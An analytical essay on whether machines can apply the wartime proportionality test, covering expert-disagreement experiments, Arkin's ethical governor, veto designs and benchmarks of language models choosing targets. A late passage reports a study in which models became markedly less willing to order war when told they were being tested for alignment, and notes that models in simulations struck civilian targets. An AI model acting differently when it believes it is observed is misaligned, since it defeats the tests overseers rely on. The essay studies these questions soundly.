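If experts agreed on the answers, a machine could learn from them even without a formula. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested for agreement among 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 Americans without expertise.

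In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, the researchers summarize their experiment. Each participant read about an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and an attack on a fairly small airbase. Those who considered the target legitimate could call the attack permissible only with no risk to civilian life, permissible with almost any number of casualties, or permissible up to a number they specified. They could also say they had no reasoned answer. The researchers also varied details that should make no difference, such as which target came first and whether participants had seen some other number beforehand.

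Experts and officers understood the principle better than the other participants. They were less likely to choose the extreme answers and permitted more casualties for the headquarters than for the airbase. Irrelevant details influenced the academics as much as people without expertise, but had no significant effect on the officers.

The numbers varied so much that, for both targets, the standard deviation in every group was larger than the mean. These are the answers for the headquarters, among people who gave a number.

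| | Academic experts | Military officers |
|---|---|---|
| Median permitted casualties | 125 | 50 |
| Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles | 450 | 183 |
| Gap divided by median | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The officers' answers varied less in absolute terms only because their numbers were lower; relative to the median, they varied as much as the academics' answers. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles of the academics' answers were 100 casualties apart. At least a quarter of the academics would have allowed 450 casualties or more, while half would have allowed no more than 125. These experts could not tell a commander whether an attack expected to cause 200 casualties was lawful.

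Nationality mattered as well. American academics and officers permitted more casualties than their counterparts from other countries, and agreed less among themselves.

An earlier experiment helps explain the pattern. In 2016, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mordechai Kremnitzer and Sharon Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to assess a plan for a targeted killing, varying the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm to people's rights. Respondents were more likely to call the plan proportionate when the goal was more important or the harm smaller. But political hawks called it proportionate 91% of the time, centrists 78% and doves 52%. The researchers found no sign that the goal or the harm influenced hawks and doves differently.

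The headquarters experiment probably exaggerates how much officers in one army would disagree in practice, because participants answered from a short description, without colleagues, staff lawyers or a commander's guidance. An army can also make its officers more consistent by giving them a common limit. This consistency would not show that the limit was correct, since officers could be just as consistent with a limit of 20 as with a limit of two.

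In response to the findings, Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute argues that proportionality should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. This is good advice, because it is much easier to check whether someone looked for civilians than whether 50 was the right number. But a commander who has followed every step must still make the comparison and decide whether the remaining harm is excessive.

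### What a machine would learn from people who disagree

A designer who trains a machine on expert judgements has to decide how to combine them. Suppose five experts would permit 10, 40, 50, 200 and 5,000 casualties. The mean is 1,060, so a machine trained on the mean would approve an attack with 500 expected casualties, which four of the five experts would forbid. The median, 50, is much less sensitive to extreme answers, but it still depends on which experts the designer asks. In the experiment, a machine trained on the officers' median would have permitted 50 casualties at the headquarters, and one trained on the academics' median would have permitted 125.

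A cautious designer could let the machine approve only attacks that, say, at least nine out of ten experts would permit, and leave the rest to a person. This rule would be very restrictive, however, because if more than one in ten experts chose the "no risk" answer, the machine could not approve any attack that endangers a civilian.

Grading the machine is even harder. If three-quarters of experts would permit an attack, two experts picked at random give the same verdict only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A machine that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a random expert 75% of the time, so it appears to outperform the experts when it has only learned the more popular answer. At the median, where experts split evenly, no answer can agree with more than half of them.

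A designer can test with more confidence whether the machine's forecasts match what happens, whether the harm it permits rises with the importance of the target, and whether irrelevant details affect its decisions. But a machine could pass all these tests and still permit ten times as many deaths as it should, because the tests would show only that it was consistent, not that its limit on harm was acceptable.

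In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three commercial language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in 90 simulated international crises. The models controlled countries and chose among military actions, to which he had assigned casualty values. The clearest result concerned distinction, because targeting a civilian object is wrong whatever the military advantage. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90.

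Drinkall's results on tolerance for casualties are harder to judge. The average casualty value of the models' choices rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 later on. That may be a dangerous drift, but a human commander might also accept more harm as a crisis became more serious. Drinkall says he is not comparing the models with objectively correct answers. He also tested general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, so the figures do not measure current or military systems. They do show that a buyer who chooses one model over another can also be choosing a level of civilian harm, knowingly or not.

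*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up by some of the researchers behind the headquarters experiment, accepts that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges an action by the character it expresses. Proportionality would then depend on whether a commander acted as a conscientious person would, with real concern for the civilians. If this view is right, no score based on casualty numbers could show that a machine had complied.

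### Could a machine apply the test?

Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, and that a future weapon would satisfy the law if it carried out that analysis as well as a person. Expert disagreement helps their case in one respect. If commanders share no skill that leads them to the right number, a machine doesn't fail the test merely because it lacks that skill. The essay that ICRC published raises the possibility that it is enough for people to find a machine's decisions reasonable at least as consistently as they find human ones. This is a concession, because its author wants to prohibit autonomous weapons, though he thinks a prohibition has to rest on a different principle.

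He also gives the example of a missile that may have a clear view of the people at its target only in the last fraction of a second, too late for anyone to intervene. If the missile could recognise them and divert to open ground, it would protect civilians better than one that could not, but it would in effect be deciding whether to kill.

The first objection to computing proportionality concerns the information a machine would need. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally and identifying the individual object. Proportionality can usefully be divided in a similar way, into forecasting harm, estimating military advantage and comparing the two. Machines are best suited to forecasting harm. Estimating military advantage requires knowledge of the whole campaign, including what other units are doing and what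 the enemy has in reserve. Sari notes that a deployed weapon has far less capacity to process information than a headquarters, and expects such weapons to perform only some tasks near the end of target selection for the foreseeable future.

The comparison is the biggest obstacle, because somebody has to set the ceiling on civilian harm. A better processor or a larger database would not help, since the experts whose answers went into the database would still disagree. A mistake in the ceiling is also more serious when many weapons share it. If 1,000 commanders judge separately, some will be too permissive and others too strict, but if 1,000 weapons share a ceiling that is too high, all of them will be too permissive.

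The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different tasks. A machine could plausibly check a forecast of civilian harm against a limit that a commander has set, and choose the least harmful means available, but it has no way to determine what the limit should be. The ICRC's position, as Sari describes it, is that legal assessments may never be delegated to a machine. That seems too broad if it would stop a missile from diverting when its forecast exceeds the commander's limit, but it is right that setting the limit may not be delegated.

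This suggests giving the machine a veto over attacks and no power to approve them. A commander might authorise an attack on a vehicle and set a limit of one expected death. If a bus then stops beside the vehicle and the forecast rises to 12, the weapon aborts. If the forecast falls to zero, the weapon is still not allowed to switch to a target she has not authorised. A mistaken veto could leave a dangerous enemy in action, and an enemy could deliberately trigger a veto by moving near civilians. The veto also depends on what the weapon can detect. At Minab, a missile counting people in the open might have found nobody, because the children were inside the school.

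## What happens when such rules are built into machines?

Engineers can build a moral rule into a weapon as a veto or as an optimiser. A veto either blocks or allows a single proposed action. An optimiser scores all the available actions and returns the best one. Max-min and the expected-deaths rule are optimisers, while a casualty limit that a commander sets before launch is a veto.

A veto needs only the facts that its prohibition mentions. To obey a ban on firing at vehicles marked with a red cross, a weapon has to recognise the emblem, but it doesn't have to forecast deaths or rank targets. An optimiser needs a forecast for everyone each action might affect. If it also has to consider military advantage, it needs a way to compare that advantage with lives, and the law provides no common unit for this.

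Vetoes are also easier to combine than goals. A designer can add a second prohibition without deciding how much it matters compared with the first, because each prohibition only removes actions. If the prohibitions remove every attack, the weapon does not fire. A designer who adds a second goal to an optimiser must weight it against the first, and the optimiser holds fire only if somebody has included not firing among its options.

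An optimiser also tends to choose options whose harm has been underestimated. Suppose a drone can release a bomb from ten positions, each of which would cause one death on average, but the forecasts range from 0.4 to 1.6 deaths. The optimiser picks the position forecast to cause 0.4 deaths. If the commander's limit is 0.5, the attack goes ahead, although none of the positions actually meets the limit. The more positions the drone searches, the more likely it is to find one whose forecast is much too low.

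### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for a weapon that follows moral rules contains vetoes and an optimiser. Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech published it in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. It operates only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility.

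1. **Identification.** The governor turns sensor readings into statements such as "the target is in the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". If confidence in the target's identity is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot doesn't fire, though it may move to get a better look.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks the statements against bans taken from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. If any ban applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
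3. **Obligations.** If nothing forbids the attack, the governor checks whether an order requires it, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Without such an order, it blocks the attack.
4. **Least harm.** The governor takes the most effective weapon and discards any release position that would violate a ban. It picks the remaining position with the lowest expected "carnage", an estimate of casualties and damage to buildings. If this is too high for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the robot doesn't fire.

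The third step is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that no order requires. If the mission's planners forget to cover a situation, the robot holds fire.

In the fourth step, the governor uses a table to look up the limit on incidental harm for the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. The table permits no harm at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin and his colleagues invented these limits for the prototype, so whoever fills in the table makes the hardest moral judgement, rather than the governor.

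The published algorithm also stops at the first weapon that is within the limit. If a 500-pound bomb would cause a low amount of harm and the table permits that much, the governor never checks whether a missile would cause none. It could therefore approve an attack that breaches the duty of precautions. Making it check every weapon would be easy, but someone would then have to decide how much effectiveness to give up to reduce the harm. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while the missile has a 20% chance and endangers them within 20 feet.

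### What the simulation showed

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone whose software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack.

In the other scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a stationary taxi. No rule banned the attack outright, and an order required it. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the flats, then found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table permitted limited harm for this target, so the governor approved the attack.

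The simulation gave the governor the information that is difficult to obtain: who the enemies were, where the hospital and taxi were, and how far each weapon's effects would reach. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that accurate identification was "a major assumption". They usefully showed that software can apply a set of rules to correct statements about a battlefield, but they didn't show that a drone could produce those statements.

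Like the American casualty estimate, the governor also ignores any doubt that remains once a target has passed the threshold for identification.

### Can rules cover a battlefield?

The most common objection to the governor is that sensors can't reliably tell fighters from civilians. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* replies that this depends on the task. Distinguishing tanks from cars within a fixed area is much easier than deciding whom to shoot at a checkpoint, and recognizing a large red cross on a roof is easier still. This is a good reply for some weapons, but accepting it means conceding that the governor isn't suitable for many places where civilians live.

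American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. Dakota Digital Academy argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired, because its rules would have included the hospital's coordinates and a ban on attacking anything marked with the emblem. That holds only if someone has loaded the right coordinates or the drone detects the emblem. At Minab, the main targeting database listed the school as military, so a ban based on that database would not have protected it.

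Another objection is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. A rule against shooting people who surrender is easy to state, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to signal and may look like one lying in ambush. Dakota Digital Academy accepts this objection and proposes supplementing the rules with machine learning, so that a weapon acquires moral habits from training, rather as a child does. Arkin opposes this because operators couldn't predict such a weapon's behaviour and the weapon couldn't explain its choices. His opponents answer that people are also unpredictable and often invent their reasons afterwards.

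Arkin has the better argument about vetoes, because a commander needs to know before launch what a weapon will not do. But his own design would probably depend on machine learning too. A modern drone would use a trained classifier to identify a target as a combatant, so people could inspect the governor's rules but not how the classifier made the judgment those rules most depend on.

Arkin also lets a human operator override the governor. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would then go to military lawyers for review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. An override helps when the governor's assessment of the scene is wrong, but it requires a working radio link and enough time, and armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for situations that have neither. The override also means the governor can't stop a determined operator from committing a war crime.

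Arkin's most general reply is that a robot only has to behave better than human soldiers, who often break the law. Whether meeting that standard would justify using a robot is a separate question from whether the governor works.

### Weapons that only refuse

A designer can avoid some of these problems by limiting what the machine decides. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, propose a "minimally just" weapon, whose ethical rules would only block attacks on protected people and objects, such as a marked hospital. People would still choose the target and judge whether the expected harm was excessive. These rules would be useful even in an ordinary guided missile aimed by a person.

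Leben's safety catch would block fire at anyone who is not an active threat. It could prevent mistakes as well as some deliberate crimes, such as shooting a prisoner.

| Design | What the machine must recognise | A wrongful killing it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally just weapon | Protected people and objects | Children in a school that looks like a military building |
| Safety catch | Whether the person is an active threat | A bystander behind a real gunman |
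| Ethical governor | The target, its surroundings, the expected harm and the target's importance | A civilian whom the software confidently labels as a fighter |

The safety catch would protect people whom the law allows an enemy to kill, such as the cook asleep in his barracks or a soldier burying a mine that will explode tomorrow. Leben's bulletproof robots could arrest the soldier, but a human patrol might have no safe way to do that. The catch would then shift the danger to whoever walks down the road the next day.

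The minimally just weapon is closer to what existing law requires, so armies are more likely to accept it. Its weakness is that most civilians carry no sign that they are protected, so a weapon that recognises only emblems and listed sites would spare an ambulance but hit a family car.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, suggests a sensible limit on machine learning in weapons. He would let a weapon use what it has learned by itself to restrain or check an attack, but not to start one. Mistakes in learning would then usually cause a missed attack rather than a civilian death. But one of his own rules breaks this limit by letting a weapon attack after it learns from observation that a target is hostile.

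### Wrong refusals and false red crosses

Musandu also warns that Arkin's governor could become a "choke" that blocks so many lawful attacks that the weapon is useless. He gives no figures, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an army plans 1,000 attacks, of which 20 would hit a protected site by mistake. The weapon detects 90% of those sites, but also wrongly detects a protected site in 5% of the other 980 attacks. It stops 18 of the 20 mistakes and blocks 49 lawful attacks, so almost three-quarters of the attacks it blocks are lawful.

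The veto could still be worth having. If each mistaken attack would have killed ten civilians, the veto saves 180 lives. It leads to more deaths than it prevents only if each wrong refusal results in more than about 3.7 deaths (180 ÷ 49). An army can usually attack a parked radar an hour later, so refusing to fire at it does little harm. If the target is a launcher about to fire rockets at a town, a refusal could lead to far more than four deaths. A sensitive veto would make little sense for a gun like Phalanx, which has seconds to stop a missile and rarely endangers civilians.

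A commander who sees that most refusals are wrong may turn the veto off or override it by habit. Designers could make the veto less sensitive, but it would then miss more protected sites. They could also make it stricter for attacks that can wait than for urgent ones.

The enemy may exploit the veto too. If a weapon never fires at a red cross, an army can protect an ammunition lorry by painting one on it. The law forbids this misuse, but an army that is losing its lorries may do it anyway. Real ambulances would then be in more danger, because soldiers who have found ammunition under a red cross are less likely to respect the next one.

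A list of hospital coordinates is harder to fake than painted markings, since an outside body can check each entry before anyone adds it. The list doesn't protect ambulances, because they move, and the enemy can still park beside a listed hospital. Alternatively, the weapon could hold fire and send its images to a person, who can look for other evidence and order a different attack. The enemy would then gain a delay rather than complete protection. This seems the best arrangement for most planned attacks, though it fails when the weapon has no radio link.

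### Weights taken from a simulation

The governor leaves people to decide how much harm a target justifies. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to get part of that judgement from data. They imagine a commander who uses a computer to explore far more options than anyone could review. People would design the ethical measures beforehand, the computer would set the weights that combine them into one score, and people would then choose among the best options. Akay and colleagues assume that someone has already found acceptable measures, including one for proportionality.

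Their method runs each option through many simulated situations and calculates the variance of each measure, which is how widely its scores spread around their average. For each measure, it then works out what share of the total variance belongs to each option. It converts the shares into entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal:

entropy = −Σ (share × ln share)

weight = entropy of this measure ÷ total entropy of all measures

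Akay and colleagues illustrate this with an invented autonomous weapon that protects a patrol from approaching armoured vehicles. The example uses two measures, force protection and proportionality. A higher score for force protection favours attacking, and a higher score for proportionality means an attack is more likely to be permissible. The method ranks two options, each a kind of scenario in which an army might use the weapon.

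| | Force protection: average (variance) | Proportionality: average (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

For force protection, the shares of the variance are 7 ÷ 9.5 = 0.74 and 2.5 ÷ 9.5 = 0.26, which gives an entropy of 0.58. For proportionality, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8, and the entropy is 0.50. The weights are therefore 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality. Scenario 1 scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94, and scenario 2 scores 8.92.

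They also try two other ways of setting the weights. One gives more weight to the measure for which the simulated shares differ more from an expert's estimates. The other compares each measure's entropy with that of the other measures.

| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from the expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
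| Entropy relative to the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The second method reverses the ranking, giving proportionality a weight of 0.93 because the expert's estimate was further from the simulation on that measure. If the expert had estimated the shares for proportionality perfectly, it would have had no weight. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement is important, but this method doesn't measure how important the expert thinks proportionality is. The third method gives equal weights whatever the data, because with only two measures its formula produces the same number for both.

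The first method contradicts its own premise. Akay and colleagues argue that a measure deserves less weight if its variance is similar for every option, but the method gives it more weight, because entropy is highest in that case. For example, if force protection had a variance of 4.75 in both scenarios, its weight would rise from 0.54 to 0.58.

Even with a corrected formula, how much casualties vary between scenarios would not be a moral reason to change their weight. Akay and colleagues suggest that if casualties are high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision and should have less weight. Deaths can't help anyone choose between options that all kill the same number of people, but an ordinary sum already accounts for this, because adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Reducing the weight makes each death count for less, which matters as soon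 as someone finds an option that kills fewer people.

The formula also measures how much the results of one option vary between situations, when it should measure how much the options differ from each other. Suppose one attack kills ten civilians in every simulated situation and another kills none. Neither result varies, so there is no variance to divide into shares, even though ten lives depend on the choice.

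Akay and colleagues have a partial defence in that the commander approves the scale for each measure, and the scale is supposed to reflect how much the measure matters. But then the moral weighting is in the scale. Doubling every score for force protection would double its influence on the result without changing the weights.

Spread could still help testers decide which situations to simulate more often. Akay and colleagues say an autonomous weapon could also use it to decide whether to fire, but that would be dangerous. In their example, the weapon's target classifier has a precision of 85%, so 15 of every 100 objects it labels as targets are something else. The scores don't account for these errors.

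### Language models that choose targets

Language models, the software behind chatbots, have no explicit decision rule that anyone can inspect, so researchers infer one from the models' choices. Drinkall had each of his three models play all six imaginary countries in a crisis. In each of 14 turns, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

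| | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | About a third | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 1.50 | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 16.83 | 14.77 | 17.43 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |

Six countries could take a total of 252 actions in 14 turns. If they had chosen at random, about 42 of those actions would have been strikes on civilian targets. Even LLaMA-3.1 averaged fewer than four such strikes, so the models strongly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough to be trusted with weapons.

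The civilian strikes were also concentrated in certain simulations. Gemini-2.5 made 27 in five of its 30 simulations, and LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 in 20 of its 30, which is just over five per affected simulation for both. The models therefore differed in how many simulations included attacks on civilians, but hardly in the number of attacks within each of those simulations. A veto that removed the five civilian targets from the list would have prevented all these strikes. But real hospitals don't come labelled as civilian targets, so a veto in a real weapon would depend on recognising them first.

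The casualty values are less informative. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a value by averaging the deaths in three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. He then averaged the values of the strikes each model chose. A model that hits ten bridges and a refugee camp, valued at 86, has a total of 136 but an average of only 12.4. If it hits only the camp, its total falls to 86 but its average rises to 86. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, so the measure leaves out civilians who live beside an airbase.

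Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to attack. He also had no human players for comparison, so his results can't show whether officers would have done better.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested nine models in *WARBENCH*, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law identified the legal constraints in each scenario. Li and colleagues measured how often the models' recommendations complied with the constraints and, separately, how often the responses mentioned them, since a response can cite a rule and still recommend breaking it.

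The leading commercial models mostly complied with the law, but small models designed for portable hardware had violation rates of nearly 70%. Performance also fell sharply when Li and colleagues compressed the models or withheld information. Asking a model to write out its reasoning first reduced violations. These results matter for autonomous weapons because a weapon whose radio link is jammed can use only the computer it carries. The compliance scores are more convincing for clear prohibitions than for proportionality, since experts disagree widely about how many deaths are excessive.

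*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models' knowledge of the rules with 519 prompts based on the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. It measures both accuracy and refusals to answer. Results varied substantially across the 21 models tested. A model with a high score can answer questions about doctrine, which is easier than applying doctrine to an unclear image of a building.

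An experiment about starting wars, rather than choosing targets, produced the most troubling result for anyone who relies on such tests. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order a war. He set each of five facts, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, to either low or high. In half of the trials he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

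With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. The change was mainly because success and public support lost influence. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the relative influence of civilian victims.

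Chupilkin tested only one unusually direct sentence and doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive. But if targeting decisions are equally sensitive, a model could pass a legal test and then apply a different rule in use. Testers could check for this by running the same scenarios with and without any sign of a test. A fixed veto in ordinary code avoids this problem because prompt wording can't alter it.

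### What remains untested in the field

None of these studies put a moral rule in control of a real weapon. Arkin's group used a simulated drone, Akay and colleagues drew 1,200 numbers from a distribution instead of running a full simulation, and the researchers who tested language models used written scenarios. Arkin told Hyman that the US Defense Department gave him little or no feedback after he handed in his project. Armed forces may have run trials without publishing them.

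The studies therefore do not measure how many civilians a veto would save, how many lawful attacks it would block, or how often operators would override it. An army could learn some of this on a test range without firing at anyone. It could put out marked ambulances, unmarked vans and military lorries with false emblems, fly a drone over them in smoke and poor light, and count the correct and incorrect vetoes. It would be much harder to test how an enemy would adapt once it knew what the weapon would not attack.

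## Should a machine apply the rule at all?

Many people would object to letting a weapon kill even if its forecasts were accurate and everyone accepted the rule it used to choose among the outcomes it predicts. Philosophers call an objection deontological if it would hold even when the weapon achieved an army's legitimate aims with fewer deaths than soldiers would cause, so improving the weapon's sensors would not resolve it.

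### The case for delegation

A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him may have two seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened civilian. If he waits and the driver is a bomber, he dies. A robot in his place could let the car come closer, because losing it would cost only money. This advantage disappears if soldiers are standing behind the robot, and an army might program an expensive robot to protect itself.

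Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has argued that designers can also leave out the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings and a critic of these weapons, accepted that they would not act out of revenge, panic or spite.

A machine might follow the law better than a soldier would, even if the machine doesn't understand it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, distinguish mistakes of fact, such as taking a camera for a gun; of moral judgement, such as giving too little weight to a civilian's life; and of execution, such as knowing what to do but reacting too slowly. They think machines could make far fewer mistakes of fact and execution than soldiers, which might more than make up for having no moral judgement.

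Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. He describes an experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. The officers ignored how reliable their sources were and gave more weight to evidence that supported the conclusion they reached. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

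Heller also cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of those in Afghanistan. Compassion doesn't make a soldier less likely to misidentify someone. Armies could therefore gain much from better identification, though a machine with outdated data would make the same mistakes.

Heller argues that an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people have given it, so a person has decided to kill. He isn't troubled that this person doesn't know who will die, since this isn't new. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, hunts for any submarine within range, and soldiers have long fired into areas where they only suspect an enemy is hiding.

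The torpedo is a good counterexample to the claim that a killer must know which target he will hit. But deciding about one attack still differs from writing a rule for thousands, because the person who writes the rule may never think about most of the situations in which it kills someone.

### The freedom not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to fight fascists, but he didn't shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked too much like himself.

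Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base an objection on such cases. They assume that machines would obey the law at least as well as soldiers do. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier can always hold back, out of pity, principle or whim. A machine programmed to use all the force the law allows would attack every lawful target it found. Its targets would lose hope that someone might spare them, which Shany and Shereshevsky regard as a loss of dignity for everyone involved.

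Heller replies that this freedom saves few people. A crew bombing from 25,000 feet can't see what anyone on the ground is wearing. He also cites figures from the Vietnam War suggesting that 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy. Those figures don't show how often the same soldiers spared someone, since a soldier who usually fires may still hold back once.

Heller argues more convincingly that mercy can put others at risk. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the enemy would now learn where their trenches were. The German may also have gone on to kill someone.

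Another difficulty with the appeal to whim is that a designer could make a weapon spare one lawful target in 50 at random. This would give its targets some hope, but hardly anyone would think it restored their dignity. Orwell's restraint seems valuable because he saw a reason for it, and a designer can write some reasons into rules. Leben's safety catch, which blocks fire at anyone who isn't an active threat, would probably have spared the man with the trousers. Leben's max-min rule would also make a robot capture an enemy whenever it safely could. On paper, these rules require more mercy than the law does.

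Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine capable of this kind of restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the objection. The objection is strongest against a weapon that applies only the legal test.

The objection doesn't apply to a machine that can only veto. A soldier using one is as free to hold back as before, and the machine will sometimes stop him when he would have fired.

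### Can a soldier pass on his permission to kill?

Skerker and colleagues think an autonomous weapon wrongs even the enemy soldiers whom the law allows it to attack. Their argument starts from the view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other:

1. Killing a person violates a right unless that person has given the right up.
2. By taking on their role, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. In return, they may attack those enemies.
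3. A person can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties, who can understand the value of a life and consider whether to spare it.
4. A machine can't do this, because it has no life of its own to value and no death to fear.
5. A soldier may not pass his permission to something that could never have received it directly.

They compare the soldier to an accountant, who may read a client's financial documents but may not send them to another firm. A rifle doesn't raise this problem, because the soldier himself chooses the target.

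A reviewer put a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. If the weapon is simple, it is only a tool, and the soldier who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, so soldiers could give up their rights to it after all. The researchers accept the point about simple weapons but answer that a sophisticated one could follow the rules well merely by seeing and reacting better than people, without understanding anything about the value of life.

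This answer shows that a machine could be competent without being a moral agent, but it doesn't show why a tool should need permission once it is competent. The accountant may use a spreadsheet without asking the client to trust it, and a better spreadsheet would not change that. Heller would say the same of a weapon, however sophisticated. A defender of the objection would have to show that choosing individual targets makes a weapon more like the other firm than like the spreadsheet.

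The argument also persuades only those who accept its starting point, which revisionists such as McMahan reject. Skerker and colleagues say they are mainly trying to explain why many people find these weapons grotesque, and they leave open whether the objection outweighs the lives a machine might save. One of the three admits that he or she does not find death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

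They extend the argument to civilians, who in their view accept the risk of incidental harm only from someone who can be reluctant to cause it. The argument would therefore count against a machine that chose between the farmer and the nurse, even if a person had selected the radar as the target. A commander could reply that she considered such choices beforehand, picked the rule and accepted responsibility for its results. She would have weighed the civilians' lives, though in general terms rather than one by one.

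If a machine can only veto, the soldier still selects the target, so nobody has to give up a right to the machine. This is less clear when the veto diverts a missile in flight, because if there are people near the new point of impact, the machine has chosen whom to endanger.

### Killing as a human judgement

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that judging whether to kill is a human responsibility. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he writes that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." Skerker and colleagues explain his view that people write laws of this kind for other people to interpret. Due process includes the right to question whether a rule suits the case, and to appeal to someone who can understand the answer.

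Suppose a weapon's rule is to attack anyone carrying a rifle towards a base, and a boy finds a rifle and brings it to the gate to hand it in. A guard might realise that nobody meant the rule to cover the boy, but the weapon would still apply it.

If due process requires a hearing, however, almost all killing in war is wrong, whoever does it, because a sniper's victim has no hearing either. If it requires only that responsible people think carefully about the rules, the designers and commanders of an autonomous weapon could do that too. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves find it unclear what makes a soldier's decision morally different from the decision to program and deploy a weapon for the same lawful attack.

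Asaro argues more convincingly that a person has to set the limit on civilian deaths, because a machine can't find it in the judgements of experts who disagree. But this doesn't show that a person must also fire every shot.

Asaro's objection does apply to some vetoes. A machine that can only veto will never kill the boy, but if it wrongly blocks an attack on a rocket launcher, the people the launcher is firing at may die because a machine applied a rule to a case that the rule didn't suit. On Asaro's view, they too should be able to rely on a person who can question the rule, which is an argument for letting someone override the veto when there is time.

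### Does human approval solve the problem?

An army could let the machine recommend attacks and a person approve them. In 2014, ICRAC, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed three conditions for meaningful control. The person must understand what is happening in the target area, have enough time to think about the target, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

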